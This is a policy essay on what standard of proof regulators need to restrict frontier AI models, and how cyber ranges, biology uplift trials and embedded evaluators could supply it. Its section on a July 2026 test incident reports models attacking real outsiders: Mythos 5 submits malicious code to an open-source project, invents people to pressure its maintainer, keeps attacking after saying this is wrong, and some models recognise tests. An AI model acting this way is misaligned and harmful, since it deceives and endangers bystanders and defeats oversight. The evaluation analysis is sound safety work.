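To judge whether a company will abuse its position, a regulator looks at its owners, the laws that bind them and the promises they have broken. New owners can solve that problem, as Congress hoped they would for TikTok, but they can't make a product less dangerous. If the most trusted company in America had bought Anthropic on 12 June, Fable 5 would have been just as good at finding flaws in software. Officials feared an attack by a customer, probably someone Anthropic had never met.

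The telecom rulings are therefore a poor fit for a dangerous model from a trusted developer. A judge who read them strictly would clear the developer because it has no hostile owner, and would find no guidance in them on how easily a stranger can get past the safeguards. The rulings would fit a developer that officials suspected of planting a backdoor, which is roughly what the Pentagon alleged, though Judge Lin found no basis for it.

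The chemical rulings are closer, because they deal with what a product does once it is out in the world. But they leave out human intent. Benzene does not search for the worker with a faulty mask, whereas an attacker looks for the weak point and tries again. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests. A filter that good might settle the matter in a chemical plant. A person who rewords a request 1,000 times has a

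1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent and the developer doesn't close the account.

The need for intent can also reduce the danger. Benzene harms workers whether or not anyone intends it, but a model that could help build a weapon does so only if someone wants a weapon and has the money and patience to continue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, distinguishes between discussing the safety of a knife and discussing the safety of a knife on a playground.

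Nuclear power may be a better comparison than telecoms or chemicals, because its rules cover both a dangerous technology and hostile outsiders. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator failed to take adequate security measures. When a model breaks out of its own test, as several did in 2026, no outsider is involved, and the chemical comparison works rather well.

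### The debate over evidence-based policy

Much of the argument about standards goes back to SB 1047, a California bill on severe AI risks that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

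Casper and colleagues, who quote both, respond by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive limit, but they think it is a reason to impose duties to register, test and report. They also complain, fairly, that five of the seventeen authors did not disclose ties to industry, though this doesn't affect the argument.

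Both camps would want more evidence before a ban than before a duty to report, so they are closer than their tone suggests. Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which counts prediction as evidence alongside observed harm. It says that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict the damage. The report takes no side on particular bills and doesn't settle how convincing a prediction has to be before a government may act on it.

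Legislatures have mostly kept to points of agreement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers American state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

### Waiting for an incident

A rule that allows restrictions only after an incident will appeal to anyone who distrusts forecasts. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They were not proposing an incident rule, but under one, officials would not need that estimate. The rule would also protect companies from abuse, since an official who dislikes a developer can imagine a danger more easily than he can make up an incident.

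But the first incident may be the catastrophe. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successful flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Evidence of an incident can also be hard to get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that many lawsuits over AI fail before trial because claimants need evidence to persuade a judge to order disclosure, but need disclosure to get that evidence.

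A regulator following this rule would usually err by acting too late, most often on rare and severe harms. The rule would now let a regulator act on hacking, because models have broken into other companies' systems, but still not on biological weapons.

### More likely than not that a significant risk exists

Justice Stevens's benzene test would let a regulator restrict a model without showing that a disaster was likely, and judges already know how to apply it.

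Two American proposals could work with it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) includes, as one option, a rule that an agency could act when a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with the safeguards in use. Representative Obernolte's House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Neither proposal specifies how probable a "significant" or "material" risk has to be.

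That gap is a serious problem because a regulator has no curve for malicious users of a language model like the one OSHA could at least fit to workers' exposure records. If a court insists on a number, the regulator may have to make one up, as Justice Marshall feared. The rule would tend to miss dangers that experts think quite possible but less likely than not, and to delay restrictions in a field where models change every few months.

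Anthropic's version could introduce new errors. One of its suggested safeguards would stop the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk, so officials could do nothing if the evaluator missed a danger. And if a developer's own report can trigger a restriction, the developer has a reason to soften its wording. Anthropic anticipates that companies will shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

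### Serious and substantiated concern

Under the EU's test for mitigation, officials need less certainty but still need an evaluation. They could require better safeguards after one worrying result, while other tests were still running. This could save weeks, which matters when any user might discover the flaw.

The Cato Institute (2026) warns that if Washington had to approve models in advance, officials would probably punish companies they disliked, and that the danger is greater for a product people use to express themselves. A standard as vague as "concern" would give a hostile official much the same opportunity, even without a requirement for advance approval. Rozenshtein called the June export letter "standardless", and it arrived while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

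The likely error with AI models is a false alarm. There is some way around every current model's safeguards, so an official who looks for a concern will be able to substantiate one.

### Capability alone

The California report's nuclear weapon example is the best argument for this rule, because some abilities are so dangerous that a regulator should not have to prove anything beyond the ability itself. A fixed threshold is also hard to change without anyone noticing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who fears a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk gradually rises once companies abandon "binary thresholds".

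Few of a model's abilities resemble a bomb, though. The ability to find flaws in software also helps the people who fix them, and much of what a model can explain about chemistry is in library books. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new AI rules until researchers understand the marginal risk. Bommasani and Singer's group is much more willing to act, but it also tells policymakers to centre their decisions on marginal risk.

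The FRONTIER Act's definition is meant to account for marginal risk. It excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's main defence in June was that weaker models could do the same things. That defence might fail under this clause, although another part of the definition refers more loosely to assistance that is "not publicly available". The narrow wording makes sense, because if every developer could excuse a dangerous ability by pointing to the others, officials could never restrict any of them.

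A rule based on capability alone would wrongly restrict useful models whose safeguards work, and it would restrict more of them each year as ordinary models reached the capability threshold.

### Making the developer prove safety

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) cites several authors who would put the burden of proof on developers. Buhl and colleagues want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hadfield and Clark would make them buy compliance services in a regulated market. The reasoning is that a developer knows its model better than any regulator and should bear the risk of failing to show that it complies. Shifting the burden would also break the circle that defeats claimants in court. However, the paper proves mathematically that regulators can design such schemes for some rules but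 not for others.

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so the outcome depends on how much evidence the regulator will accept. AEI, a Washington think tank, adds that licensing leaves fewer competitors and makes their products more alike. It also points out that Anthropic discovered the dangers of its Mythos model in its own tests and responded without a government mandate, but this is evidence about only one developer. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, would also rely on voluntary testing, but because they think the administration has no power to require it.

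This rule would keep some safe models off the market, especially those of small companies that can't afford the paperwork, and it might let through a dangerous one with impressive documentation. Kierans and colleagues cite research on how Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while formal requirements were met.

### A graduated rule

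Each of these rules suits some measures better than others. Suspicion is enough to justify testing a model but far too little to justify banning it, and a standard strict enough for a ban would stop officials from investigating. A law could set a separate standard of proof for each measure.

| Measure | What the regulator would have to show | Expiry | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, documents and access | A specific reason for suspicion, or abilities close to those of the best models | When the tests end | Written objection, without a pause |
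| Temporary limit or suspension | A serious and substantiated concern, based on a documented test with the safeguards on | 45 days, once | Independent hearing within 10 days |
| Longer restriction | More likely than not, a significant risk that milder measures would not control | 90 days, renewable once | Court review of the evidence |
| Lasting ban | The same, with an independent evaluator's confirmation | Two years | The government must win in court first |

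A small calculation shows why the steps should differ. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Of the models it flags,

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

are dangerous. That is a substantiated concern, but about two suspensions in three would be mistakes, which is tolerable for six weeks and hard to defend for years. If a second, equally good test also flags the model, the probability rises to 81%. If the second test clears it, the probability falls back to 5%. The tests have to be independent, since two evaluators who ask the same questions will make the same mistakes.

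The FRONTIER Act comes close to this design. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and bear the burden of proof.

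Some of the bill's checks on the Secretary are weaker than they look. He would need only "adequate evidence", which could mean almost anything. He would have 30 days to decide after the developer asked for a hearing, he could choose the hearing officer, and courts generally could not intervene until he issued a final order. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so under the bill it could have ended without a judge seeing the evidence. The bill also sets no limit on renewals, so a string of 90-day orders could become a permanent ban. The schedule in the table would allow at most 225 days (45 + 90 + 90) before the government had to persuade a court.

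OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether anyone should have the power to block a model's release. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), while Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to sue to obtain these remedies, with provisional measures that end automatically unless a court upholds them. Suing first makes sense for a lasting ban, but it is too slow when criminals could use a bypass of the model's safeguards within hours.

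For a lasting ban, the ordinary standard of proof would be better than "clear and convincing" evidence, under which a regulator who was 65% sure that a model carried a serious chance of mass casualties would have to leave it on sale. The regulator should, however, have to prove more things, including that neither stronger safeguards nor a restricted list of customers would be enough. To avoid the dozens of comparisons that the EPA faced in the asbestos case, the law could require officials to answer only the alternatives that the developer puts forward.

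Guarding against the retaliation Cato worries about requires a separate protection. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. In June, that would have meant testing rival models before singling out Fable 5, or at least during the suspension. Anthropic would clearly benefit from this rule, but so would any other developer that might come into conflict with a government.

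The law must also define when a developer gains rights in its model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that due process requires a clear answer. Release is the natural point, because restricting a model before release mainly causes delay, while restricting it afterwards disrupts customers who have built products on it.

Developers who publish a model's weights need different treatment, because nobody can recall the copies. A regulator has to act before release, so it should be able to order a 45-day delay on the proof needed for a temporary limit. The FRONTIER Act already lists releasing weights among the changes that can call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The delay would allow a second test before the weights spread, and a developer whose model passed would lose about six weeks.

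## How evaluations could meet the standard

A second test during such a delay would make the result more reliable, but it would still show only how the model performed in a test. To impose a longer restriction under the schedule above, a regulator would have to prove a significant risk, which depends on much more than a test score.

### From a score to a finding

A dangerous test result means a serious risk to the public only if six things are true. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

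| What has to be true | Evidence that fits | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Many runs of a realistic test | Few runs, or a poor set-up |
| The ability holds outside the test | Trials in real laboratories, attacks on defended networks | Tests leave out real obstacles |
| It adds marginal risk | The same task with only the internet, or with rival models | No comparison group |
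| People with intent could reach it | Price, skill needed, account records, intelligence on attackers | Most would-be attackers stay hidden |
| Safeguards would not stop them | Skilled testers attacking the complete product | Testers switch the safeguards off |
| The harm would be large | Past attacks, outbreaks and accidents | Few past cases |

A regulator doesn't have to prove all six in the same way. Four are facts about the model: whether it has the ability, whether the ability works in the real world, whether it adds anything, and whether the safeguards fail. The other two, the number of people who would misuse the model and the damage they could do, determine how large the risk is. The regulator would not have to identify a victim, as in the benzene case, or name a criminal.

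The four facts must all be true, so the doubts accumulate, as in *Clapper*. If officials are 80% sure of each fact and their doubts are unrelated, they are only 41% sure of all four, which falls short of "more likely than not" even though each fact meets that standard. At 90% each, they would be 66% sure of all four and would meet it. They should therefore spend their money on the weakest point instead of repeating a test the model has already passed.

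### An attack on a simulated company

The best recent evidence of a capability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI model tries to break into. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover password data for the main administrator of the research systems. AISI did not plant an attack route for the models to find, and told them only the goal.

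GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

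Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would do this only about 5% of the time, so the tested model's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

It is less certain that the ability would hold against a real company. Zorz lists several ways the range was easier to attack. It had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have made the models more effective. The test may therefore overstate the models' ability in some ways and understate it in others, and nobody knows which error is larger.

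AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the newer models can do much more than OpenAI's previous one, but AISI had not yet tested other companies' latest models on the range. OpenAI could therefore argue, as Anthropic did in June, that rival products can do the same. AISI could answer this argument by running those products and timing human experts on the same network.

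The test provides no evidence about safeguards, because AISI ran the models with them disabled. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but OpenAI chose the requests, and the figure covers only the model's own refusals, not OpenAI's monitoring of accounts it considers risky. A regulator would need to know how often a persistent attacker gets past the refusals and monitoring combined.

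Under the schedule proposed earlier, the Zero Energy result would easily justify an order for more tests. It would not yet justify suspending a model, because suspension would require a documented test with the safeguards on.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is harder to test because a person has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

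Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it. None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. More of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

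The result for the core tasks is weak evidence that AI did not help, though a developer would quote it. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

In a further analysis combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that it helped at all was about 85%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their range implies about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success. A regulator relying on this analysis would win if the law required some help, but not if it required a doubling. A court should give this analysis less weight than the planned one because the researchers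 added it after the trial.

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate what a beginner can achieve with it.

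The laboratory trial suggests why the gap widens when people do hands-on work. Participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Predicting laboratory success from a benchmark is like estimating benzene's danger at low doses from workers exposed to much higher ones, because in both cases nobody has measured the relationship that the prediction relies on.

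Trials by developers have so far provided weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic in 2025, as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. Suppose a developer puts five people in each group, and four succeed with the model and one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least that favourable to the model about 10% of the time. A pilot like this is a good reason to run a bigger trial, but it can't support a lasting restriction. A pilot of this size that finds no difference also can't rule out that the model helps.

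The models in the 2025 trial are also out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly tenfold in the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026. Models' biology capabilities may have advanced more slowly, but nobody should clear a late 2026 model based on this trial.

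Trials also take time. This one lasted eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after it ended, but the temporary suspension proposed earlier lasts 45 days. A regulator would have to use quicker tests to justify a suspension and keep human trials for longer restrictions, preferably starting the trials before a dispute arises.

### How one trial can pass and fail

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group. Ten succeed without the model and 22 succeed with it, a gain of 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by luck from one such trial to the next, is

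√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) = 0.051,

or about 5.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 12, from about 2 points to 22.

To turn this into the probability of a given gain, an analyst needs a prior. A flat prior treats every size of gain as equally likely before the trial. The result is then a bell curve centred on 12 points, which gives these probabilities:

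| Gain the law requires | Probability that the true gain is larger |
|---|---|
| Any gain | 99% |
| 5 points | 91% |
| 10 points | 65% |
| 15 points | 28% |

If the law requires a gain of more than 10 points, a 65% probability meets the "more likely than not" standard but would probably fail "clear and convincing". The same data meet both standards if the law requires any gain at all, and neither if it requires 15 points. The size of the required gain can therefore matter more than the standard of proof, which is a good reason to set the required gain before anyone sees the results.

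Making the trial bigger would raise the probability of a gain above 10 points only slowly, because the required gain is so close to the measured one. If each group had 200 people and the success rates stayed the same, the probability would rise from 65% to 71%. Reaching 90% would take about 1,100 people in each group.

The developer's experts would also attack the flat prior, under which a gain of 60 points is as likely as a gain of 6. They might propose a sceptical prior centred on zero, with about a two-thirds chance that the true effect lies within 5 points either way. The probability of a gain above 10 points then falls to 12%, but the probability of some gain is still 95%. Neither prior is neutral, so the regulator should publish its results under several priors and explain which one it relies on.

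Even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty about the size of the risk. A gain of 12 percentage points would mean 2.4 extra successes a year if 20 people a year seriously attempted the task, but only 0.012 if one person tried every ten years. Those two assumptions differ by a factor of 200, while the ends of the trial's interval differ by a factor of about 11. Evidence about how many people intend to try has to come from other sources, such as police files, intelligence reports and developers' records of the accounts they have closed.

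### Why a failed test proves little

In April 2026 AISI tested an Anthropic model on two earlier ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It never completed the other range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

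The warning was justified. By May, AISI had tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, which completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a rise that large about 18% of the time. The improvement on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss as luck. An official who had concluded in April that the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong within weeks, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

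A model can also score low because evaluators didn't try hard enough at elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. In one set of tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens of text per task so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a score.

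Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A weak test would reveal the ability in only 40% of the models that have it. If the model fails that test, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 38%.

If a model has a 50% chance of having an ability, failing a thorough test that reveals the ability 95% of the time would reduce that chance to about 5%. A developer who wants credit for a failed test should therefore have to show how hard the evaluators tried.

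Results can also depend on the target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be right because the defences were different, but neither would support a general claim about "hardened systems".

Leaked questions cause the opposite error by inflating a model's score. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the answers to a public test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but only 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, which would explain some of the gap. Still, if a regulator relied on the 100% score, the developer could object that the model had already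 seen the answers. Using new questions would largely prevent that objection.

### When the test became the incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges when some of them began acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* says the models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure their full ability, AISI had left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

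The investigators reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

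Internet access made the test more realistic but also more dangerous. A capable attacker would have it, so a test without it might underestimate the model, but it also let the model reach strangers. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it appear that the task could not be solved within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

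AISI set out to collect capability evidence and also ended up with incident evidence, but its own choices had contributed to the incident. A regulator that tests models itself could end up judging a developer for something the regulator's own settings helped cause, so an outsider should review the case. AISI arranged for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to review this incident.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% by the usual formula. The true uncertainty is wider because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A court should hear about this before it accepts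 21% as a failure rate.

The British institute lost control of a test, and Anthropic found four other such incidents in evaluations that a single outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then investigated whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the scene with a simulated internet and edited the summary the model used to continue its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. After they added a section telling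 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A developer's questionnaire is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave during a long task, so officials need to watch the model do one.

Some models recognise tests, which makes their observed behaviour harder to trust. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the models might behave worse in ordinary use.

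AISI has promised monitoring that can stop a run in progress and tighter limits on internet access. These changes are necessary, but they may make some tests less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests. Evaluators could partly compensate by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use.

### What a usable record contains

A good record begins with a threshold written down before the test. OpenAI has one for "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

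A company can act on that basis, but a regulator who did so would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Words like "many" and "hardened" are also open to dispute. Two laboratories could apply a threshold in the same way if it specified the test, the number of runs, the computing budget and the score, such as eight successes in twelve runs at no more than $500 per run.

Vague thresholds cause disputes even between people who have seen the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

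Rules sometimes have to change during a study, and a regulator should be free to change the rules of its own evaluations if it reports the changes. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, then relaxed one requirement on the second day because so few people were passing the first task. They reported the change, so readers can judge whether it mattered.

Repeating an evaluation helps most when a different team does it with different materials. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took place on a network with the same router mistake, so another 12 runs there would not show how much the mistake helped. A second team that built its own network might be able to show this. The error range in the record should therefore cover faults in the set-up as well as chance, even if officials can only describe those faults in words and not put a number on them.

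The developer also needs to see the evidence and be able to respond to it. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted ones. Both published their findings on 23 October, including where they differed. Officials could use the same arrangement for a classified benchmark.

If a reply changes the regulator's mind, the public should be able to see how. METR (2026) did this in May when it published the original and updated versions of another review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. Replies also protect the regulator, because a developer will usually find an omission sooner than a court. EU judges annulled the titanium dioxide warning because experts had overlooked one relevant factor.

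### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evidence is available only inside a company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can study that material and publish their conclusions.

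Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any information from the report that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers.

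METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. A report like this is much better than a developer's own, because an outsider has seen the evidence and is free to disagree, as METR did over the warning threshold.

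The redacted report would be weak proof in court. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A judge can't tell whether a conclusion is reasonable without seeing evidence of that kind. The Supreme Court's leniency in *Biestek* applied to an informal disability hearing, not an ordinary trial. An AI law should therefore give the regulator and the reviewing court the complete report, and the public the redacted one.

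Deeper access may bring more redaction, because evaluators see more commercially sensitive information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information for METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redactions were important to its conclusions.

OpenAI says it has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to a general study of a company's practices, but it could use up most of a 45-day suspension. The law should make clear that a request to delay publication does not stop an evaluator from reporting to the regulator.

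These arrangements also depend on the company's consent. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. That removes financial pressure, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The company can also stop giving consent. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to AISI to test, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A regulator that may have to defend a restriction in court needs a legal right of access, like the one the EU's AI Office has.

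METR's November reports are about how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, so they don't cover misuse by customers. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to study misuse next. From inside a company, they could count how many users seek dangerous help, how often those users try again after a refusal and how often they succeed. These counts would provide evidence on intent and on how safeguards work in practice, which is the hardest evidence for outside testers to get.
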